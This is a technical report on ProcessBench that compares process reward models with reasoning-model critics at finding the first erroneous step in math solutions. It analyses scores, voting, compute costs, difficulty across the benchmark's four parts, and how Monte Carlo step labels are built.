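Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs and 19 prompted critics for the first ProcessBench results, published in December 2024. The only two reasoning models among the critics, o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview, ranked first and second overall. But the verifiers did not all get the same number of attempts. QwQ-32B-Preview's score came from a vote over eight answers, and with a single answer it scored below the best PRM.

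### The scores of December 2024

The averages below are unweighted means of the balanced F1 on the benchmark's four parts, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

| Verifier | Type | How the team ran it | Average F1 | Average F1 with one greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Reasoning model as critic | One sample | 87.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning model as critic | Vote of eight | 71.5 | 49.1 |
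| GPT-4o | Other critic | One greedy answer | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Other critic | Vote of eight | 61.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | One pass | 56.5 | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | One pass, threshold set on GSM8K | 42.1 | – |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | One pass | 31.5 | – |

Zheng and colleagues trained the PRM that scored 56.5 themselves, on the human step labels of PRM800K, after removing every problem that also appears in ProcessBench. The other two PRMs in the table came from outside groups.

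With 3,400 solutions, the standard error of an average is about one point, so chance could easily explain a gap of less than 2 to 2.5 points. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct are therefore tied. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's 4.7-point lead over the PRM800K model is probably real, but it shrinks to 2.0 points when the critic gives only one answer. The other gaps in the table are far too large to be chance. o1-mini scored 16 points higher than QwQ-32B-Preview and 31 points higher than the best PRM.

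The PRMs also varied widely. The PRM800K model, which was trained on human step labels, scored 25 points higher than Math-Shepherd, whose labels came from sampled continuations. It also beat 14 of the 19 critics. The results showed that one reasoning model was far better than everything else and that most of the available PRMs were poor, but they did not show that prompting a language model generally works better than training a verifier.

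Setting the thresholds on GSM8K doesn't explain why the Skywork models did badly. With the best threshold for each part, the average rose only from 42.1 to 43.9 for Skywork-PRM-7B and from 36.4 to 38.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Even these higher averages, which are upper limits because the thresholds were chosen using the test labels, are more than 12 points below the PRM800K model's.

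### One answer or a vote of eight

For each open critic, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight answers per solution and kept the most common one. They also ran each model once with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. With greedy decoding, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 70.9 on GSM8K, 56.3 on MATH, and 34.6 on both OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Its average of 49.1 is 22 points below its voted score and 7 below the PRM800K model. Zheng and colleagues call QwQ-32B-Preview competitive with GPT-4o, but they ran GPT-4o only with greedy decoding, and it scored 13 points higher than QwQ-32B-Preview when both used that method.

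Voting made much less difference to most of the other large critics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained 2.7 points and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gained 2.9. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 14.1 to 5.1. Voting cancels mistakes that vary between attempts but reinforces those a model makes nearly every time, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected almost every sound solution.

QwQ-32B-Preview's mistakes evidently varied a lot between attempts. On OlympiadBench, voting over eight attempts raised its accuracy from 37.8 to 61.4 on flawed solutions and from 31.9 to 54.6 on sound ones, so the vote did more than make it stricter or more lenient. One possible reason is that a long chain of thought sometimes goes in circles and never reaches a usable answer. That would count as a mistake on flawed and sound solutions alike, and the other attempts would usually outvote it.

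*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a similar score, 50.9, for a single check by QwQ-32B-Preview. To use extra computation in another way, the researchers also asked the model about one step at a time, showing it only the problem and the steps so far, instead of asking for the first error in the whole solution. ProcessBench solutions average 7.56 steps, so this takes about as much computation as a vote of eight.

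| Model | One check of the whole solution | Vote of eight | Each step separately | Each step separately, with a vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per solution | 1 | 8 | About 7.6 | About 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

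The two DeepSeek models are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is the finished version of the preview. QwQ-32B gained only 2.3 points from voting, so the much larger effect on the preview seems to have been due to a weakness of that early release. For all four models, checking each step separately worked better than voting, although the difference was only 0.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Separate checking prevented the models from looking ahead to later steps, but it presumably made them examine each step more carefully.

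Zheng and colleagues sampled one answer per solution from o1-mini, without voting, because OpenAI's interface did not allow custom decoding settings. Of the two reasoning models in the December 2024 test, o1-mini was therefore the only one to beat the PRMs in a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, both released in 2025, also beat the 2024 PRMs with one check per solution.

### Models of the same size

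The comparison of December 2024 also mixed up two differences, because the leading critics were much larger than the PRMs. QwQ-32B-Preview has 32 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion, while the best PRM had 7 billion. (OpenAI has not published o1-mini's size.)

A fairer test of training compares a PRM with the model it started from. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted as a critic. After training on the human step labels in PRM800K, it scored 56.5 as a PRM without writing any reasoning, so training was far more effective than prompting at this size.

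The next PRMs came in January 2025, when *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presented Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, both trained on step labels that two automatic methods agreed on. On ProcessBench, which had appeared about a month earlier, the smaller model scored 73.5 and the larger one 78.3. Both beat QwQ-32B-Preview's voted score of 71.5 but were well below o1-mini. The 72B PRM was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which had scored 45.5 as a critic when eight of its responses were combined by vote.

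Zhang and colleagues also tried an outcome reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, by having it score each step as if the step were a separate solution. Although it was trained to score only whole solutions, it averaged 38.9, more than Math-Shepherd and several other PRMs.

Small reasoning models needed a lot of computation to match the new PRMs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 54.5 with one check per solution, 19 points below the Qwen PRM of the same size, and needed about 60 checks to match it. The larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B did better, but with one check they still scored 3 or 4 points below the 72B PRM.

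The Qwen PRMs may have had some advantage on this benchmark because they were trained on solutions written by Qwen's math models. Two of those models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, also wrote some of the solutions in ProcessBench. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers trained on the output of older models do poorly on solutions from newer ones.

### What a check costs

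A discriminative PRM only has to read a solution, whereas a reasoning model also writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token that it reads or writes, so

cost ≈ 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Suppose the problem and solution take up 1,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter critic writes 4,000 more. The actual length varies widely with the model and the problem.

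| Verifier | Tokens | Operations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, one pass | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 72B PRM, one pass | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10 |
| 32B critic, one answer | 5,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 23 |
| 32B critic, vote of eight | 33,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 151 |

The last row assumes that the critic processes the solution once and reuses the result for all eight answers. On these assumptions, QwQ-32B-Preview's vote used about 150 times as much compute as a pass of the PRM800K model and scored 15 points higher. It used about 15 times as much compute as a pass of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored higher than the vote. The difference in waiting time can be even larger, because a model can process all the tokens of a solution in parallel but must generate its own tokens one after another.

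Before a PRM can be used, its training steps must be labelled, and Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate of 17 billion tokens from a language-model judge for this work. A critic that votes over eight answers, writing 32,000 tokens per solution, would use that many tokens on about 530,000 solutions. A PRM therefore makes more sense for someone who needs to score millions of solutions during training than for someone who wants to check a few thousand. This comparison assumes that the PRM stays useful, but Zhou and colleagues argue that general models improve so quickly that a specialized verifier soon goes out of date.

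Spending more computation on checking solutions can be worthwhile even if it leaves less for generating them. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares verifiers under best-of-N sampling, which generates N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Under a fixed compute budget, reasoning models choosing among 8 solutions outperformed PRMs and ORMs choosing among 64 by 4.3 to 6.6%.

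Other methods may also provide the benefit of voting with less computation. Zhou and colleagues developed one that estimates from a critic's internal activations whether the solution is sound, then shifts those activations to make the critic stricter or more lenient. The critic writes only one check. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the method beat voting on ProcessBench by 3.7 points using a quarter of the computation.

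### The standings in 2025 and 2026

The most recent broad set of ProcessBench scores comes from *LSR-Ben* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding errors in science and logic and also reruns ProcessBench for comparison. It tests the critics with thinking mode off and on. The open models' scores are means of three runs, and the closed models' scores come from a single run. None of the scores use voting across multiple outputs.

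The table below adds the scores of two generative PRMs, which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, reported.

| Verifier | Type | Average F1 | With thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Reasoning model as critic | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning model as critic | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Reasoning model as critic | 80.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Discriminative PRM | 78.3 | – |
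| Universal-PRM-7B | Discriminative PRM | 77.8 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning model as critic | 76.5 | 65.9 |
| GPRM-14B | Generative PRM | 75.8 | – |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative PRM | 74.3 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning model as critic | 73.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Discriminative PRM | 73.5 | – |

The best reasoning models still outperform process reward models (PRMs), but by much less than in 2024. Gemini 3.8 Flash is 6 points ahead of the best PRM, and GPT-5.5's lead of 1.8 points could be due to chance. The biggest change is among small models. Qwen3-4B matches Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with a single answer, whereas the 7B reasoning model of early 2025 needed about 60 checks.

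Comparing the same model with thinking on and off isolates the effect of long reasoning better than comparing different models. Thinking added nearly 20 points for Qwen3-4B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and 7 for GPT-5.5, but only about one point each for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A critic with thinking off can still write a review before it answers, because the prompt asks it to go through the solution step by step. For the stronger models, that written review may be enough to find most of the errors in ProcessBench.

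The best PRM scores on ProcessBench have improved little since January 2025. GPRM is meant to remove a limitation of earlier PRMs by showing the model the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In an analysis of PRM mistakes, its developers found that adding the later steps cut the share of errors placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. This finding is hard to reconcile with the good results that reasoning models got from checking each step without looking ahead. The benefit on ProcessBench looks modest. GPRM-14B scored 1.5 points higher than GenPRM-7B, a model half its size, and 2.5 points lower than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which GPRM's developers left out of their ProcessBench comparison.

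Small gaps between papers mean little, because the test procedure affects scores so much. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 with a vote among eight answers and 55.1 with one greedy answer in the original paper, and 52.6 as a mean of three runs in *LSR-Ben*. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. When the model checked each solution in one pass, it accepted only 79.3% of the error-free solutions. When it instead checked each step against the steps before and after it, rechecked doubtful places, and compared the most likely sources of the error, it accepted 95.3%. It found as many errors as before, so its balanced F1 rose from 80.0 to 87.4. On *Hard2Verify*, asking for a verdict on every step instead of the first error raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's score by 4.6 points.

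Wu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running all their models under one procedure, with a vote of eight. Their percentages are the share of all solutions labeled exactly right, so they aren't comparable with balanced F1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 83.2%, close to gpt-oss-120b's 84.7%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 76.7%. This is the best evidence that scores on ProcessBench can still separate a strong reasoning model from a strong discriminative PRM.

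Their own verifier, OPV-32B, is both a reasoning model and a process reward model. They trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to check solutions, using labels from human experts. This raised its accuracy on ProcessBench from 75.8% to 80.9%, still below gpt-oss-120b. On the team's own, harder test set, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 71.9%, compared with 57.9% for gpt-oss-120b, though the test set's similarity to OPV-32B's training data probably helped. The result suggests that the benefits of reasoning and training on step labels can add up, and that the two approaches were rivals in 2024 partly because of which models existed then.

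ProcessBench no longer ranks the strongest reasoning models reliably. o1-mini's 87.9 is higher than every score in the 2026 table, but a small model from 2024 probably doesn't check mathematics better than GPT-5.5. The two scores come from different papers and from one run each, but sampling error is too small to explain a gap of nearly 8 points. Part of the reason may be that newer models are stricter than the human experts were. On the science and logic solutions in *LSR-Ben*, GPT-5.5 with thinking off flagged a step before the labelled one in 41.7% of the flawed solutions, compared with 16.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Some of those earlier steps could be correct and others could contain real errors that the annotators let pass, but the score counts every early flag as a mistake.

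Reasoning models lead PRMs by much more outside mathematics. On the nine science and logic subjects of *LSR-Ben*, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 64.4 with thinking on, 27 points above the 37.4 of the best PRM, again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. That gap is more than four times the gap on ProcessBench. Most of these PRMs were trained only on mathematics. VersaPRM, an 8B model trained on other subjects as well, beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on *LSR-Ben* by 34.1 to 26.5 but lost to it on ProcessBench by 51.5 to 73.5. The PRMs came close to the reasoning models on ProcessBench largely because they specialized in the kind of problem it contains.

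## How accuracy falls from grade-school to olympiad problems

An average score on ProcessBench doesn't show the large differences between the benchmark's four parts. Every strong verifier that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024 scored highest on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and lower on the two olympiad parts, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Some verifiers lost only a tenth of their score, while others lost most of it.

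| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Share of GSM8K score kept on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 88% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, vote of eight | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, vote of eight | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 52% |
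| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 50% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 30% |

A PRM's score doesn't have to collapse on olympiad problems. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels kept 65% of its grade-school score on Omni-MATH, nearly as much as QwQ-32B-Preview, and 74% on OlympiadBench, where QwQ-32B-Preview kept 66%. Without voting over eight responses, QwQ-32B-Preview kept only 49% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the existing PRMs generalized poorly to hard problems, which is true of Skywork-PRM-7B, and suspected that the automatic labels used to train most of them were the cause.

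The share of its GSM8K score that a model keeps on Omni-MATH is a crude measure, and it is meaningless for weak verifiers. Qwen2-7B-Instruct has a share of 144% even though it scored poorly on both, with 8.4 on GSM8K and 12.1 on Omni-MATH.

### Missed errors and rejected solutions

Balanced F1 can fall because a verifier identifies the first erroneous step less often or because it rejects correct solutions more often. The cause differed between verifiers.

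| Verifier | Error accuracy: GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Correct accuracy: GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 80.2 | 74.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 61.4 | 55.7 | 95.3 | 54.6 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 45.8 | 45.2 | 91.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1 | 35.7 | 29.8 | 95.3 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 90.5 |
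| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 17.9 | 14.0 | 82.9 | 31.9 | 41.9 |

o1-mini mostly lost error accuracy. If it had gone on accepting 97.9% of sound solutions, its Omni-MATH score would have been 84.8 instead of 82.4, so rejected solutions explain only a small part of its 10.8-point fall.

QwQ-32B-Preview rejected almost half of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench, compared with one in twenty on GSM8K. Its OlympiadBench score of 57.8 would have risen to 74.7 if it had matched its GSM8K accuracy on correct solutions, but only to 65.4 if it had matched its GSM8K accuracy on solutions with errors. False alarms therefore lowered its score more than missed errors did. GPT-4o shows the same pattern, so it isn't limited to reasoning models.

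Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct still accepted more than 90% of sound solutions on both olympiad parts, but it located fewer than a third of the errors. Nearly all of its fall comes from error accuracy, and the same is true of the PRM800K model. If used to filter solutions to hard problems, QwQ-32B-Preview would reject many sound ones, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would accept most of the flawed ones.

Skywork-PRM-7B's accuracy fell on both correct and flawed solutions, partly because its threshold was set on GSM8K. With the best threshold for OlympiadBench, its accuracy rose from 31.9 to 48.1 on correct solutions and from 17.9 to 18.9 on flawed ones. Fewer false alarms can help on flawed solutions too, because a PRM that flags a sound early step gets no credit for finding the real error later.

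QwQ-32B-Preview, GPT-4o and Skywork-PRM-7B all accepted a larger share of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH than on OlympiadBench, although the Omni-MATH problems are supposed to be at least as hard. This is probably because the 241 Omni-MATH solutions that the experts judged correct come from the easier problems. Those solutions are also shorter, averaging 7.4 steps, compared with 8.7 on OlympiadBench.

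### Why the olympiad parts are harder

Besides harder mathematics, the olympiad parts have longer solutions, less certain labels, more flawed solutions with right answers, and a different set of models writing the solutions. Any of these differences could lower a score by itself.

Length changes the odds of a lucky guess. Flawed solutions have 5.3 steps on average in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH, so a verifier that picks a step at random is right about 1/5.3 = 19% of the time on GSM8K and 1/8.6 = 12% on Omni-MATH. If it also answers −1 half the time, its error accuracies are 9.4 and 5.8 and its correct accuracy is 50, which gives a balanced F1 of 15.9 on GSM8K and 10.4 on Omni-MATH. The chance level therefore falls by about a third with no change in the mathematics. (A cleverer guesser could do better on both parts, because errors cluster in the early steps.)

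Real verifiers depend much less on luck. Suppose a verifier truly locates a share k of the errors and guesses among the n steps for the rest, so that

error accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

For the PRM800K model, an error accuracy of 53.1% with n = 5.3 implies k = 42%. With the same k and n = 8.6, its error accuracy would be 48.9%. It actually scored 29.8% on Omni-MATH, so lower odds of guessing correctly explain about 4 of the 23 points it lost. For o1-mini, they explain 1 of the 14 points it lost.

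Longer solutions also give a verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags each sound step with probability p, it accepts a sound solution of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. QwQ-32B-Preview accepted 95.3% of the sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, implying a p of just under 1%. At that rate it would have accepted 92% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, but it accepted only 54.6%.

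Both calculations assume that a step is as easy to check in a long solution as in a short one, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues, who proposed checking each step against the steps before and after it, tested this with a structured arithmetic task that let them increase the depth of reasoning without changing the kind of mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, checking the work block by block, scored 99.4% at the smallest size, 72.3% at three times that size and 46.6% at four times. The accuracy of their own method declined more slowly, to 56.5%. Depth alone can evidently reduce a verifier's accuracy sharply, but the test covers a wider range than the increase from five paragraphs to nine, and artificial arithmetic may depend more heavily on earlier results than a typical solution does.

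Disagreement over the labels might explain a larger share of the accuracy loss for the best verifiers. The experts' agreement with the final labels of flawed solutions is about 7 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, so a checker as good as the experts might lose that much error accuracy. That is half of o1-mini's loss, but less than a third of the PRM800K model's and a sixth of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's.

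A verifier that only solves the problem itself and compares answers can't detect errors in flawed solutions that reach the right answer. These solutions are much more common in Omni-MATH than in GSM8K, so the highest error accuracy such a verifier could reach drops from 96.6% on GSM8K to 65.9% on Omni-MATH. o1-mini exceeds that limit with 74.8% on Omni-MATH, so it must have found the error in at least 68 of the 259 flawed solutions that end with the right answer. The limit doesn't explain the low accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which located about 214 errors in all and so missed or misplaced the error in at least 286 of the 500 solutions with a wrong answer.

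The parts also differ in which models wrote the solutions. Four models wrote nearly half of the flawed solutions in GSM8K, the easiest part (96 of 207), but were left out of the olympiad parts.

This probably made the GSM8K errors easier to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers, including answers to 2,347 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, the team used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or got basic arithmetic wrong, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then build a consistent argument on it.

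Harder mathematics is still the most plausible reason for the largest falls in accuracy. Longer solutions and uncertain labels together explain perhaps 10 of the 44 points of error accuracy that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lost, and they explain little of QwQ-32B-Preview's false alarms. But ProcessBench has no set of olympiad solutions matched to GSM8K solutions by length and author, so nobody can tell from its scores how much of the rest is due to harder mathematics and how much to stronger authors.

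### Newer verifiers notice the errors but misplace them

By 2025 the best verifiers almost never accepted a flawed solution as correct, even on Omni-MATH. The table shows the results Wu and colleagues got with a vote of eight, converted to ProcessBench's measures.

| Verifier | Part | Flawed solutions rejected | Exact step named | Sound solutions accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
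| gpt-oss-120b | GSM8K | 98.1 | 87.0 | 97.9 | 92.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Omni-MATH | 99.3 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | GSM8K | 97.1 | 86.0 | 97.4 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Omni-MATH | 97.5 | 73.1 | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GSM8K | 90.8 | 76.8 | 98.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Omni-MATH | 91.0 | 64.0 | 88.4 | 74.3 |

All three verifiers rejected at least as large a share of flawed solutions on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K. gpt-oss-120b accepted 5 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so it rejected at least 254 of the 259 flawed solutions that reached the right answer. The scores fell because the verifiers marked the wrong step as the first error more often and rejected more error-free solutions. On Omni-MATH, gpt-oss-120b marked the wrong step in 174 flawed solutions and was off by a single step in 79 of them.

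On the olympiad problems, all three verifiers scored 86 or 87% of what they scored on GSM8K, about the same proportion as o1-mini. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the only PRM of the three, scored lower than the two reasoning models on both sets of problems, but the gap was about the same on each, so its score fell no more than theirs did.

These results cover mistakes by models from 2024. If stronger models make errors that are harder to see, as Zhou and colleagues found, a verifier that catches 99% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench could catch a much smaller share of flawed newer solutions to the same problems. The few open-ended problems that *Hard2Verify* counts in ProcessBench are all in the Omni-MATH part, where they make up about 35% of the solutions, so the other three parts don't test how well a verifier performs without a final answer to compare.

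### Does solving a problem help in checking it?

Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are generally better at checking answers too, which would be expected if harder mathematics lowers scores because verifiers can't solve the problems. The team measured each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, then compared each model's success at solving problems with its success at judging answers. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between the two was above 0.9.

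Solving ability was less closely related to judging accuracy on the hardest and easiest problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) leveled off at around 65% as solving ability increased. Even the best of these models failed on many of the hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems. Their accuracy as judges still differed by about 10 points, so being able to solve a problem was not enough to recognize a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

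The models accepted fewer right answers as the problems got harder, but their success at rejecting wrong answers followed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models often work out their own solution, get it wrong, and reject an answer that disagrees with it. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer to a hard problem. This would also explain why GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview rejected so many sound solutions on OlympiadBench.

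Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but on hard problems many such solutions contain flawed steps. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been justified. They also asked only for a verdict on the whole solution, so their results can't show whether better solvers are better at finding the erroneous step.

The two reasoning models the team added, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on, also accepted more right answers on easier problems. Unlike the other models, they rejected more wrong answers there too. Long reasoning seems to help a model find errors mainly where it can follow the mathematics.

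*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) tests this more directly. It had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 GSM8K and MATH problems from ProcessBench and separately check ProcessBench's solutions to them. On MATH, GPT-5 gave the exact label for 70.5% of the solutions to problems it had solved and for 24.6% of the others. But the underlying figures are hard to believe. GPT-5 reportedly solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, and it named the right step in 4.8% of the flawed GSM8K solutions, far below the 19% expected from guessing.

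A mismatch in step numbering may explain this. In one example, GPT-4 described the same mistake the experts had marked, a false claim about the signs of sine and cosine in the fourth quadrant, but placed it in step 3 instead of step 2, as it would if it counted from 1 and the experts' labels counted from 0. If the scoring treated nearly every flawed solution as a failure, the results mostly reflect which solutions were sound. The problems GPT-5 solves are likely to be easier, and the benchmark's solutions to easier problems are more often sound. If about four-fifths of the solutions to the problems it solved were sound, but only about a fifth of the solutions to the rest, the whole gap would appear even if solving a problem didn't help in checking it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that shared difficulty may explain part of the association.

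Not knowing the answer does not seem to be the obstacle, at least for reasoning models. When Wu and colleagues gave them the reference answers, it didn't help even on Omni-MATH, where exact accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.9% for gpt-oss-120b and from 76.7% to 74.0% for DeepSeek-R1-0528.

Models tuned for solving problems can be worse than general-purpose models at checking solutions. On Omni-MATH, the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 31.7, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 52.2. The math model accepted 96.3% of the sound solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports a similar weakness with students' work. The Qwen math model solved the problems well but was the worst of the models tested at finding the first error. When asked to correct a student's solution, it often left the first wrong step in place and made false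 deductions later, possibly to reach the known answer, even though it could carry out that step correctly when solving the problem from scratch.

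## Step labels estimated from final answers

Zheng and colleagues suspected that automatic labels had weakened the PRMs on olympiad problems. Most of these were Monte Carlo labels, which a program infers by sampling continuations of each step and checking their final answers. They need no annotators, so they are much cheaper than human labels, but they estimate how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct.

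### How the labels are made

Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset from December 2023, set the pattern. It starts with a problem whose answer is known and a solution divided into steps. To label step t, it gives a language model, called the completer, the problem and the steps up to and including t. The completer then finishes the solution K times, often with K = 8. If m of the K continuations reach the known answer, the estimate for the step is

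c = m / K

The soft label is c itself. The hard label is 1 (right) if c is above 0, and 0 (wrong) if every continuation fails.

The example below uses the cosine solution from the start of the report, with invented counts. The problem's correct answer is 152, and the solution's first error is in step 2.

| Continue from | Continuations reaching 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 8 of 8 | 1.000 | Right |
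| Step 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Right |
| Step 2 (false identity) | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Right |
| Step 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Right |
| Step 4 (n = 28) | 0 of 8 | 0.000 | Wrong |

A model completing the solution can recover from the error in step 2 by testing the identity on a number, as QwQ-32B-Preview did, and then using a correct identity. The hard labels therefore place the first error in step 4 instead of step 2.

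### Searching for the first error

Labelling every step of an eight-step solution takes 64 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error. OmegaPRM takes a solution with a wrong final answer and samples continuations from the middle step. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the method assumes that the first half is correct and searches the second half. If they all fail, it searches the first half. It repeats this until one step is left.

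In the paper's illustration, the first error is in step 7, counting from 1. A quarter of the continuations from step 4 succeed, so the search moves to the second half. Half of those from step 6 succeed and none from step 7 do, so step 7 gets the label "wrong". For an eight-step solution, this search takes 24 continuations, compared with 64 if every step is checked. The number grows with K log M instead of KM, where K is the number of continuations per checked step and M is the number of steps.

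The search is guaranteed to find the first error only if continuations never reach the correct answer after an error and at least one always does before it. If the error is in step 3 but one continuation from step 4 still reaches the correct answer, the search discards the half that contains the error and labels a later step as the first error. To limit such mistakes, Luo and colleagues removed problems that were too hard or too easy for the completer.

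OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations it has sampled, since each one with a wrong answer is another solution to search. It chooses among them partly by the value

Q = 0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length / 500)

where c is the success rate at the point from which the continuation started and length is its number of tokens. A failed continuation of 500 tokens gets 0.83 if seven of eight continuations from the same point succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. The method thus prefers mistakes that the model could have avoided. A second term favors starting points that it has rarely searched. With the same computation, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step, and they trained on 1.5 million of them.

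The labelling method was a bigger advance than the PRM it produced. The paper reports that an instruction-tuned Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Most of that gain came from majority voting over 64 solutions, which reached 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes with the new PRM added 2.2 points, or 11 problems, while weighting them with a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K added 0.4 points.

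### Future success and present correctness

Monte Carlo labels can be wrong in two ways. An incorrect step gets the hard label "right" if 3 of 8 continuations recover from it, as in the cosine example. A correct step can get the label "wrong" if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%.

More generally, if a continuation succeeds with probability p, then

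probability of the label "right" = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The formula depends only on p and K. With eight continuations and p = 10%, a step has a 57% chance of being labeled "right", whether or not it is correct.

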